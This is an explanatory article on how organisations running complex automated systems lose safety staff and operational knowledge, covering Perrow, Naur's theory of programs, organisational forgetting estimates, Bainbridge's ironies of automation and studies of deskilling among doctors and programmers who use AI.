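# Loss of safety staff and operational understanding in organisations that run complex automated systems

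## What is lost when safety staff and experienced operators leave?

Power stations, chemical plants, airliners, stock exchanges and large websites run under automatic control most of the time, but people set them up, watch them and step in when something goes wrong. An organisation that runs such a system needs a safety function, meaning people whose job is to find and judge hazards, challenge decisions and, where they have the power, stop work. It also needs operational understanding, which is its staff's ability to predict what the system will do, diagnose faults, intervene and restore service. Both can disappear as people retire, resign, change posts or lose their jobs. AI companies have had such departures too, but the problem is much older than they are, and the terms used to describe it come largely from nuclear power, medicine, aviation and web operations.

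### What makes an automated system complex

The sociologist Charles Perrow, writing after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, identified interactive complexity and tight coupling as two properties, besides size, that make a system complex in the sense used here. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts to affect one another in unplanned ways, so that the people in charge either cannot see the chain of events or cannot immediately understand it. It describes a tightly coupled system as one in which a change in one part rapidly changes the state of many others.

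One of Perrow's examples is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium broke off and stopped the flow of coolant. Engineers had installed the zirconium as an extra safety feature. Dulac and colleagues point out that accidents can also happen without a broken part, when components that each work as intended interact in an unsafe way.

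AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book on a US patient-safety website, describes the same two properties, complexity and tight coupling, from the operator's point of view. A system is complex when no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. It is tightly coupled when a process, once started, must finish within a certain time. By these definitions, many health care organisations are complex, but only hospitals are both complex and tightly coupled.

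Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will have accidents whatever their owners do. Dulac and colleagues think this is too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, and adding backups makes a system more complex. Designers can also simplify a system or loosen its links. Air traffic control does this by dividing airspace into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake before it does harm. Whether or not accidents are inevitable, coupling matters for staffing. Where effects spread in seconds, staff need to understand the system already because they have no time to learn it during a fault.

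Operators also work with their systems indirectly. In a chemical plant, they rely on gauges, alarms and valve controls. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine and computing, described the same situation at internet companies in a 2019 essay in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners. Engineers cannot see or touch running software, so they look at screens, type commands and infer the rest from a mental model of the system behind the display. Cook argues that because the software keeps changing, no model is both complete and current, so engineers pool their partial models and correct them with each new fault.

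Cook asks his readers to imagine that everyone who keeps a web business running suddenly stopped work. He compares such a business to a patient in intensive care, who survives because experts are there around the clock. The comparison is an expert's judgement unsupported by measurements, and software probably changes faster than most physical plant. Cook says web companies have one advantage over hospitals and airlines, because the engineers who repair the software are often the ones who wrote it. That advantage lasts only as long as those engineers, or colleagues who have learned from them, stay.

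### What safety staff and operators do

Safety staff find and assess hazards, challenge decisions, sometimes stop work, and investigate incidents. For example, a safety engineer at a chemical plant might notice that two alarms share one power supply. She would work out what would happen if the supply failed at full load, and object at the meeting where managers plan to put off the repair. If she had the power, she could refuse to let the plant start up. If an incident occurred, she would investigate it.

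A challenge from safety staff carries more weight when they have nothing to fear from the person they contradict. They are independent when they are free from control by the managers whose schedule or budget their findings would affect. To secure this independence, the Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2025), a voluntary guide for Britain's nuclear industry, calls for a written mandate endorsed at the most senior level of the organisation. The mandate gives the oversight team authority to go anywhere and look at anything, and includes routes for raising concerns outside the team's own chain of managers. An organisation could grant all of this and still let only production managers stop work, so access and the authority to stop work need separate checks.

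The Safety Directors Forum says the main purpose of independent oversight is to give directors assurance, meaning evidence and statements intended to show leaders or outsiders that a system is safe or under control. A board cannot inspect a reactor itself, so it relies on the teams that do the work and check it themselves, the departments that set policy, and independent functions such as internal audit, which also examine how good the other checks are. The value of this assurance depends on whether the people who produce it can still tell a safe state from an unsafe one.

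Another article in ACM Queue describes how operators keep asking what the system is doing now, why it is doing that and what it will do next. They need diagnosis to answer the second question and prediction to answer the third. Intervention means choosing an action that helps and carrying it out in time. Restoration means bringing the system back to normal without causing a new fault, and it can be the hardest of the four because parts that run well together may have trouble starting together.

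The work of safety staff and operators overlaps in practice. Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that operators always have two jobs, producing and defending against failure, though outsiders stress production in quiet times and defence after an accident. Cook also holds that safety is a property of the whole system rather than of any person, device or department. A safety department still seems worth having because it can find hazards and challenge decisions, but it cannot replace operators who shift resources to where they expect trouble and keep a way to retreat. Training courses alone do not give operators this skill. According to Cook, it also requires close contact with failure, because operators have to recognise when the system is starting to become unpredictable or hard to recover.

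### Knowledge that procedures do not hold

Much of what operators know is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and often could not. The philosopher Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist stays upright without being able to explain how, and may even believe a wrong explanation. He argues that a skilled person relies on many small cues while attending to the whole that they make up. If the person attends to the cues instead, the performance fails, as when a player looks at the bat and misses the ball. Similarly, medical students can read lists of symptoms in a textbook, but they learn to recognise a disease by practising at the bedside. An operator who feels that a pump is "not right" before any alarm sounds would be using the same kind of knowledge.

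Polanyi accepts that studies of movement can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, and that this helps in training. But he argues that such studies are always incomplete, and that the pupil still has to discover how to combine the acts. Some of what an expert knows has simply not been written down, and a good interview in the last month before the expert leaves may record it. Others learn the rest by practising alongside someone who already knows it.

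The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked on the loss of knowledge in the nuclear industry for more than two decades. Its *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (2006) describes the retirement of experts as a threat to safe and reliable operation. A 2017 successor, *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*, adds that experienced workers' knowledge is often undocumented and that their skills take years of training and experience to develop. It counts promotions and internal transfers among the causes of loss, along with retirement and resignation, so a control room can lose an expert who stays at the company.

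Written procedures have another limit, which would remain even if experts could put everything they know into words. Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, which is how people assume a job should be done, from work as done, which is what actually happens. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, traces the distinction to French ergonomics in the 1950s. He argues that whoever writes a procedure also has to imagine the conditions in which people will follow it. Someone writing a maintenance manual, for example, assumes that the right tools are available and that the previous shift finished its work. Makers of computer chips and medicines can keep conditions nearly that steady, at considerable cost. Most other industries cannot, and Hollnagel includes aviation among them.

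The gap between a plan and the actual work widens when the planner is further from the work. A technician who plans her own day soon notices when the work differs from the plan, and she adjusts one or the other. Someone who wrote a procedure for other people, years earlier and in another building, gets little of this feedback.

Hollnagel would use the difference between the written procedure and the actual work as information about how the job gets done, whereas managers have traditionally treated the procedure as correct and the difference as a fault in the worker. He does not want to force the work to fit the procedure, or to keep rewriting the procedure to fit the work, because conditions never stay the same for long. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, in a joint text, also compare the two without insisting that one is right. But some departures from procedure are dangerous shortcuts, and Hollnagel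 wants to keep variation within acceptable limits. Telling a sensible adaptation from a dangerous shortcut takes experience of the work. When the people with that experience leave, the organisation still has the written procedures, but these describe the job as the people who wrote them imagined it.

### Headcount, authority, knowledge and control

Arguments about staff losses often fail to distinguish four things, each of which can decline without the others. Headcount is the number of safety staff in post. Authority is what they are allowed to do, such as see records, object or halt the work. Knowledge is what they understand about the system and its hazards. Control is whether people can actually bring the system into the state they want, above all to a safe stop.

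In a hypothetical small chemical plant, five engineers operate a reactor that runs under an automatic controller, and they also make up the safety function. Any of them may order a shutdown, and they report to a safety director at head office, not to the plant manager. At step nine of the fourteen-step written shutdown procedure, the engineer cuts the cooling once the display shows a safe temperature. One of the five, Ruth, knows that the temperature sensor sits next to the coolant inlet, so the display shows a safe temperature about twenty minutes before the middle of the vessel is cool. She therefore waits before cutting the cooling, and has done so for so long that she has never thought to mention it. She can also tell from the way the temperature falls whether the batch is still reacting, though she could not explain how.

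Suppose Ruth, one of five engineers at an invented nuclear plant, leaves in March. By May the company has hired a qualified replacement, so the staffing chart shows five engineers again. The team has the same authority as before but knows less. Nothing looks different yet, because nobody has had to shut the reactor down since she left. The IAEA makes a similar distinction for real nuclear plants, where employees who have completed their training can do the job on their own but may be less proficient than the key experts.

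Whether control has fallen too depends on the equipment. If a separate emergency system can flood the vessel with cold water at the press of a button, the new team can still stop the reaction, though it will lose the batch. Without such a system, the team can no longer shut down safely and may find this out at step nine.

In a second version of the same year, Ruth keeps her job, but a new plant manager, who is responsible for output, requires his own signature on every shutdown order. The plant's five engineers know the reactor as well as before, and the valves still respond to their commands. But the engineers have lost the authority to order a shutdown themselves, and with it their independence.

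A damaged cable could also cut the control room off from every valve, including the emergency one. The engineers would then have lost control, even though all five are present, any of them may order a stop, and they know how to carry it out.

Suppose instead that the company cuts two posts after Ruth has spent years training the colleagues who stay. Headcount drops from five to three and the other three things stay the same, but the team has fewer people to cover when somebody falls ill.

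Headcount, formal authority, knowledge and control also need different evidence. A staffing chart can establish headcount, and a written mandate can establish formal authority. Knowledge and control are harder to check from an office because they become visible when people use them, during a drill, a fault or a real shutdown. A company that has replaced everyone who left has restored its headcount but may still lack the other three.

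The other questions take longer to answer. How quickly does an organisation lose its understanding of how its systems work, and can anyone measure that loss? Does automation make the people who supervise it less able to do so? Why would a company let its safety staff shrink, and what has happened to safety teams at AI companies? When spacecraft, refineries, aircraft, trading systems and banks have failed, did investigators find that missing staff or missing knowledge contributed? How can leaders keep claiming control they no longer have? Do staff losses make accidents more likely, or do both just occur in organisations that are already in trouble? Which rules and checks would keep safety staff, experienced operators and their knowledge in the organisation?

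## How does an organisation forget how its systems work?

A system can keep running after the people who understood it have gone, because running it takes less knowledge than changing or repairing it. The computer scientist Peter Naur made the fullest argument for this, about software, in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that programmers' main product is their own understanding of how a program deals with some activity in the world, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary.

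### Naur's theory of a program

Naur called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A student who can recite Newton's laws but does not see that they apply to both pendulums and planets does not yet have Newton's theory of mechanics.

Programmers who have the theory of a program can explain which part of the real activity each piece stands for, what the program leaves out, and why each piece is as it is. They can also find a way to make the program do something new that suits the existing design. Suppose a hospital's booking program lets two patients swap appointments, and the hospital now wants to let doctors swap shifts. A programmer who knows the design may see that the existing code can handle both, or that a rule about working hours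 prevents this. Naur held that nobody can reduce this sense of similarity to a list of criteria, any more than people can write rules for recognising a face or a tune. If he is right, even a very long manual leaves out something a person needs in order to change the program well.

His first case concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. One group had written a compiler that worked very well. A second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer, and the first group agreed to supply the annotated program text, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Several of the major plans that the second group submitted for review did not use facilities that the compiler already had and its documentation discussed at length. They relied instead on patches that would have destroyed the compiler's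 power and simplicity. The original programmers spotted this instantly and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure.

After the second group got the compiler it wanted, other programmers in its organisation took over the compiler without help from the first group. About ten years later, a member of the first group learned that the original structure was still visible, but that many different additions had made it useless.

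Naur's other case is a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated program text, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had its documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they still regularly ran into problems that the producer's fault-finders solved easily.

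Naur's evidence is two recollections, partly second-hand, and he did not look for projects in which a new team managed well with documents alone. In the compiler case, though, the documents contained the important facts and the second group had every reason to read them, but it did not see which facts applied to its problem. This rules out the simplest explanation, that somebody forgot to write the facts down.

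Naur also described programs as living, dying and being revived. In his terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. To revive it, a new team has to rebuild the theory, which Naur thought "strictly impossible" from documents alone. He advised organisations to discard the old code and let the new team solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more and possibly less.

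Naur's cases support a somewhat weaker conclusion. Programmers without the theory went on changing the compiler for years, and Naur reports that its structure decayed, not that it stopped working. He also conceded that an entirely dead program is probably rare, since new programmers usually have some contact with the old team's knowledge. Starting afresh is also risky if the old code handles rare conditions that the new team has never heard of. It seems safe to say that a team without the theory can still change a program, and the change may pass its tests, but the team cannot reliably tell a change that fits the design from a patch that will cause trouble later.

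### How fast experience fades

Naur did not estimate how fast understanding disappears, but economists have tried to, using factory and shipyard records of the hours of labour that went into each ship or aircraft. They started from the learning curve. In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that the labour needed for an aircraft fell as a manufacturer built more of them, and engineers came to expect a fall of about 20 per cent each time the total doubled. On this view experience never fades, so an aircraft built ten years ago counts as much as one built last month.

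Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped that assumption in 1990, when they studied American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, later applied their formula to airliners. In the notation used here, it is:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

K(t) is the organisation's stock of experience in month t, counted in units of output such as ships, and q(t−1) is the number of units it produced the month before. The factor λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, is the share of the stock that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, no experience is lost and K is the total number of units the organisation has ever built, as in the ordinary learning curve.

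Suppose a shipyard with a stock of experience of 100 builds nothing for a year. Since q is zero, the stock falls each month to λ times its previous level. If λ is 0.95, the stock falls to 95 after one month and about 54 after twelve, so the yard restarts with about half its experience. If λ is 0.75, the stock falls to 75 after one month and about 3 after twelve, which leaves the yard with almost no experience when it restarts.

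| λ (share kept each month) | Stock left after a year without production | Time to lose half | Level at which the stock settles if the yard builds 10 units a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3% | 2.4 months | 40 |
| 0.85 | 14% | 4.3 months | 67 |
| 0.95 | 54% | 13.5 months | 200 |
| 0.96 | 61% | 17 months | 250 |
| 1 | 100% | never | no limit |

The last column follows from the same formula. When output is steady, the stock levels off at q divided by (1 − λ), where the yard loses as much experience each month as it gains. A yard that permanently halves its output will therefore eventually halve its stock, even if it never stops work.

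Benkard had unusually good data, because Lockheed gave him the direct labour hours for each of the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. At first the hours fell along the usual learning curve, and the 112th aircraft took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak at the 181st aircraft, completed in March 1980.

The ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 aircraft well but the full series badly. When Benkard added one parameter to let experience fade, the remaining squared error fell from 12.9 to 2.9. He then also allowed for a new model with a shorter fuselage, for which only about 70 per cent of the earlier experience seemed to be useful. He estimated λ, the share of experience retained each month, at 0.96, so 61 per cent of the stock of experience would remain after a year.

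He considered several other explanations. A strike in late 1977 came when Lockheed was building few aircraft anyway, and adding it to the equation did not help. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on its payroll during the slump, labour per aircraft should have peaked when output was lowest, but it peaked when output was high again.

Benkard's own explanation starts with swings in production, which ranged from 4 to 42 aircraft a year. Lockheed laid off workers in bad years, often could not get the same people back, and had to train new ones. Its union contract made this worse. Senior workers could claim better jobs that came free and displace junior workers in a layoff, so a single opening might move as many as ten people. Many of them stayed at Lockheed but had to learn an unfamiliar task, much like the transferred nuclear experts whom the IAEA counts among its losses.

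Benkard also estimated that doubling the stock of experience cuts labour per aircraft by 35 to 40 per cent. If a year without production leaves 61 per cent of the stock, the next aircraft should need roughly 36 to 43 per cent more labour than it would have before the stoppage, other things being equal.

However, Benkard inferred experience from the number and timing of aircraft built, without records of who had left or what anyone had forgotten. The rise in hours could have come from experienced workers leaving or from the remaining workers getting out of practice. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two causes using data on ambulance companies and their staff. They also found organisational forgetting, and decay of skill accounted for a sizeable part of it. A company could therefore keep every employee and still lose ability if its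 people rarely practised. The same concern arises when automation takes over work that operators used to do by hand.

### Doubts about the estimates

Later researchers have questioned both the shipyard and the aircraft results. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives to control for changes in the mix of ships the yards were building. He found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier studies had, and wrote that the rates "may well be zero."

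A newsletter article, *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes a summary that puts the loss of knowledge at 15 to 25 per cent a month in the 1990 study and 3 to 6 per cent in Thompson's. According to the summary, a yard that stops building would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true at 6 per cent a month, but at 3 per cent it would take almost two years. These figures are second-hand, and Thompson's own remark about zero is another reason not to rely on the lower range.

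Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, raised a different objection to the aircraft result. They argued that simpler explanations account for the record at least as well as forgetting does. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, where they analysed the costs of another airliner, the MD-80. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes how the three tested their idea.

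During a strike, workers may get out of practice while supervisors and managers take their places on the production line. If the company's knowledge depended only on the workers' constant practice, costs should stay high for a while after the strike. At both McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed, costs rose slightly just before and after a strike, then quickly returned to their usual level.

They then built a model of MD-80 production that included strikes, parts shortages, and aircraft grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline may ask the manufacturer to take a spare part from an unfinished plane. The model tracked actual costs closely, including the rise when the company increased output to meet new orders. For the L-1011, they had no data on parts shortages, so they used a substitute measure. They again found that forgetting played a much smaller role than Benkard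 had found.

The strike test is good evidence that a company can survive a short absence. It is weaker evidence about resignations and retirements, because strikers come back and their supervisors stay at work during the strike. If anything, it suggests that a company can manage without one group for a while if another group knows the work. The objection about parts shortages is harder for Benkard to answer, because he had very little data on inputs other than labour. Kleiner and colleagues did not conclude that organisations never forget, but estimates of monthly forgetting range from about zero to 25 per cent, which is too wide a range to justify applying any one of them to control-room staff.

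A more basic problem is that these studies measure productivity, not safety, and the two can move in opposite directions. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) found that the shipyards had gained part of their extra output per worker at the expense of quality. An earlier working paper of the same title (Thompson, 1997) measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop serious fractures that threatened the lives of its crew. At Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker rose as quality by this measure fell and investment in equipment increased. A learning curve that counts only labour hours would show only the rise in output per worker.

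Labour hours can also fail to reflect a loss of operational understanding, because a plant may run cheaply and well for years after the last person who could diagnose a rare fault has gone. Evidence from computing projects is a little more relevant. The newsletter article *Organizational Memory Loss* reports on a 2025 study in the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* that linked staff turnover to significant disruption of outcomes in federal IT projects at 94 US agencies, although disrupted projects are not the same as accidents.

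### Counting the people who know a system

Software teams can also look for the problem using the truck factor, which is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave nobody who knows a system well. This measure does not depend on a rate of forgetting. The name comes from asking how many team members a truck would have to hit before the project was in trouble.

An analyst estimates the truck factor from the version history, which records who changed each file and when. She first decides who knows each file, for example whoever created it or made a large share of the changes. She then removes people one at a time, starting with whoever knows the most files, until the number of files nobody knows passes a threshold, often half of all files. The number of people removed is her estimate.

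In an invented project with ten files, Ana knows files 1 to 6, Ben knows 5 to 8, and Chen knows 8 to 10. If Ana leaves, nobody knows files 1 to 4, which is fewer than half. If Ben also leaves, nobody knows files 1 to 7, which is past the threshold of half, so the project's truck factor is two. In a large project, this procedure can overestimate the truck factor, because the loss of a different, smaller group might leave as many files that nobody knows.

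In 2016, Avelino and colleagues applied a method of this kind to popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that most had a very small truck factor. In the same year, Rigby and colleagues studied how much knowledge Google's Chrome browser and a project at the telecommunications company Avaya lost through turnover. Using methods that banks use to estimate financial losses, they found that a project could lose far more knowledge in a bad run of departures than in an average one, so a manager who plans only for average turnover would be unprepared for a bad run.

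The truck factor is easy to compute, but it counts people who have edited files, and editing is only a rough guide to understanding. Ana may have written her files eight years ago and remember little of them. Naur's fault-finders would have received little credit if they had diagnosed faults and left the editing to others. Because of the threshold, Ana's departure alone does not count as a failure in the invented project, even though file 3 might contain the emergency shutdown. The number is most useful as a prompt to check which files are credited to only one person and what those files do.

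### How much documentation can save

Organisations can keep much of this knowledge by writing it down. Documents can preserve settings, materials, part numbers, the order of steps, and the reasons engineers rejected an alternative. In the invented chemical plant, one sentence in the shutdown procedure would have preserved what Ruth knew about the temperature sensor.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, needed to make a warhead material code-named Fogbank again and at first could not. According to a 2009 US Government Accountability Office report on refurbishing the warheads, this was because the agency had kept few records of the process from the 1980s and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

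Good records would probably have saved the agency time. But Fogbank does not show how far a new team could have got with records alone, because the agency had lost the people as well as the records. Naur's compiler is closer to a test, because the second group had full documentation and still went wrong until it asked the original programmers. This suggests that, even with full records, the agency's new staff would have struggled with whatever the records did not lead them to notice.

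Documents also go out of date unless someone who understands each change to the system updates them. An organisation that has lost its experts may therefore have excellent documents that describe an earlier version of its system.

Barn and Clark reappraised Naur's essay for modern software engineering and accepted that theory building should underpin software design. They complained that practice concentrates on methods, notations and descriptions, and called for new tools and research to support the theory instead. Such tools might help a team build and share its understanding, but Naur's argument implies that they could not store all of it. He gave philosophical reasons and two examples for this, but no measurement.

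His remedy was for newcomers to work closely with people who already have the theory, as a music student plays under a teacher's guidance. Newcomers need to see how experienced people handle an unusual fault or a request for a change. For an employer, this means hiring the successor before the expert leaves and paying both while they overlap. Written documentation costs less, which may be part of why it appeals to employers.

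An organisation can test its documents before an expert leaves by asking a newcomer to use them to change or restart a test copy of the system. The expert watches and steps in only when necessary. Each time the expert has to step in, the documents are missing something the newcomer needed. Sometimes adding a paragraph will fix that. If the expert steps in because something "looks wrong" but cannot say what, the newcomer needs more time working with the expert.

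## How does automation weaken the understanding of its operators?

A newcomer can learn beside an expert only while the expert still does the work. Automation takes over much of that work, and experts who stop doing it get out of practice. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this can matter most in plants that rarely fail. Her paper dealt mainly with industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Almost thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) still used her argument to examine critical systems in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*.

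### The emergencies that designers leave to people

Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks operators are slow and unreliable automates whatever he can, and leaves them the tasks he could not work out how to automate. Operators then have to monitor the automatic control, and take over or call someone more experienced when it is not working.

Taking over from an automatic system requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, and an operator who has only watched an automatic plant for years may handle it like a beginner. If the output swings, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their last action. They also take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

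Automation also makes it harder for operators to diagnose problems. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and Bainbridge argues that knowledge of how a process behaves develops only when people use that knowledge and see the results. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to act quickly after an alarm has no time to do so.

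Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and someone must notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If a cooling pipe slowly clogs, for example, the controller may open the valve a little further each day, and the temperature looks normal until the valve is fully open.

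Operators also have difficulty supervising a computer that their company installed because it makes better decisions than people do. They cannot check each decision as quickly as the computer makes it, so they can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

These losses may take years to appear. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A company could easily take the good early years as evidence that its operators do not need practice.

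She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The plant should shut itself down if stopping is simple and cheap. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Her argument is therefore strongest for systems that people have to keep running through a fault, such as an aircraft in flight. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

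Bainbridge drew on earlier studies of operators, but she did not measure how fast their skills fade or how often a lack of practice made an accident worse. Recent studies of people who work with AI provide some measurements, though none took place in a control room.

### Doctors who go back to working without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, some of which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after working with it.

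Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a kind of polyp that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after it. The drop of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

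This was an observational study, so the lower detection rate may have other explanations. The season or the mix of patients may have changed between the two periods. In the second period, the doctors used AI for only some patients, and those they examined without it may have differed from the earlier patients. The researchers still found a lower detection rate after adjusting for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

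A Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors, who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9 per cent before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent with AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases.

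The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Even a temporary loss would matter in an emergency, because an operator whose automation has just failed is in much the same position as the Polish doctors and has no time to get back into practice.

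The Norwegian result also has weaknesses. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which makes a small change hard to detect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but it covered only six doctors and looked back at past cases. On this evidence, even experienced specialists may lose unaided skill, but nobody has yet shown that the loss is general or lasting.

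### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

Doctors might lose a skill they already have, whereas Bainbridge worried that later generations of operators might never acquire it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested for a similar danger in programming in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Tamkin works at the AI company Anthropic, and Shen did the research through its fellowship programme.

The researchers recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly, more than half of whom had at least seven years of coding experience. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. The researchers randomly assigned half to work with an AI assistant, which could write the full solution when asked. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the other half worked with documentation and web search. Everyone then took a quiz, without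 AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

On average, the participants with AI scored lower and learned less. Shen and Tamkin put the difference in scores at 17 per cent, which appears to mean percentage points, since The Decoder gives averages of around 50 per cent with AI and 65 per cent without. The AI group saved little or no time, finishing in about 23 minutes compared with about 25 for the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

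Their scores also varied with how they used the assistant. Those who let it generate code and then worked to understand the result averaged 86 per cent, well above the group without AI. Those who handed over the whole task averaged 39 per cent. Those who kept asking the assistant to find their errors had the lowest average, 24 per cent, and took the longest. But only 26 people used AI, and Shen and Tamkin sorted them into six patterns of use, so each average covers only a few people. Participants also chose their own way of working, so the higher scorers may simply have been better programmers who asked better questions.

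Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence of cause than the Polish comparison. But it covered about an hour of work with an unfamiliar library, and the researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could. It does not show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month on the job. The researchers think the other group learned more because its members ran into errors and had to resolve them alone, which fits Bainbridge's point that knowledge develops through use and feedback.

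Researchers have begun to use the terms "cognitive debt" and "comprehension debt" for the gap between what people understand about their software and what they need to understand to work on it. Like financial debt, this gap causes problems later. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured it for code that people had just produced.

The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short program alone, produced another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third program. The experimenters checked that the programs worked, then planted a few errors in each and asked the participants to find them. The times in the table are estimates that allow for differences between people and tasks.

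| Code | Planted errors found | Time per error found | Share of these errors that participants recognised from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 59% |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80% | 41.6 seconds | 34% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | not applicable |

Participants gained some understanding of code they produced with AI, but less than when they wrote it themselves. Using AI saved time overall. Programming took an average of 14 and a half minutes with the chatbot and almost 25 minutes without it, while searching the AI code for errors took only 30 seconds longer. But participants missed 20 per cent of the errors in the AI code, compared with 11.5 per cent in their own, and in a safety system the harm from a missed error could far outweigh the ten minutes saved.

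These were very small programs, and the participants searched them soon after producing them. Oertel and colleagues accept that their test may have measured memory as much as understanding. Other small experiments they cite had mixed results. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between people who worked with AI and people who did not. Balepur and colleagues found that students who built a website with a coding agent, which does more of the work unprompted, could recall and explain less of their code than students who used a chatbot.

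The amount of AI-generated code is a poor guide to the size of the debt. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues that someone can delegate a lot of code and still understand it by testing, explaining and maintaining it, while a single critical component that nobody understands can create a large debt.

### Companies that let AI write most of their code

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an extreme case. It reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic accepts that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity (HotHardware, *Claude Is Rapidly Building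 Its Own AI Successor*). One engineer had not written a line of code in five months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

These are the company's own figures for who wrote the code, and they don't measure who understands it. Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work, so whether they keep their understanding depends largely on how much people learn from reviewing.

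Someone who writes a program has to choose between designs and finds out why some of them fail, while a reviewer sees only the final design. Naur's argument that documents cannot convey the whole theory of a program also applies to the code under review, since code is one of those documents. A reviewer of finished code also misses what the programmer learns by making mistakes. Five of the participants whom Oertel and colleagues interviewed said their own mistakes while programming had shown them where to look for errors later.

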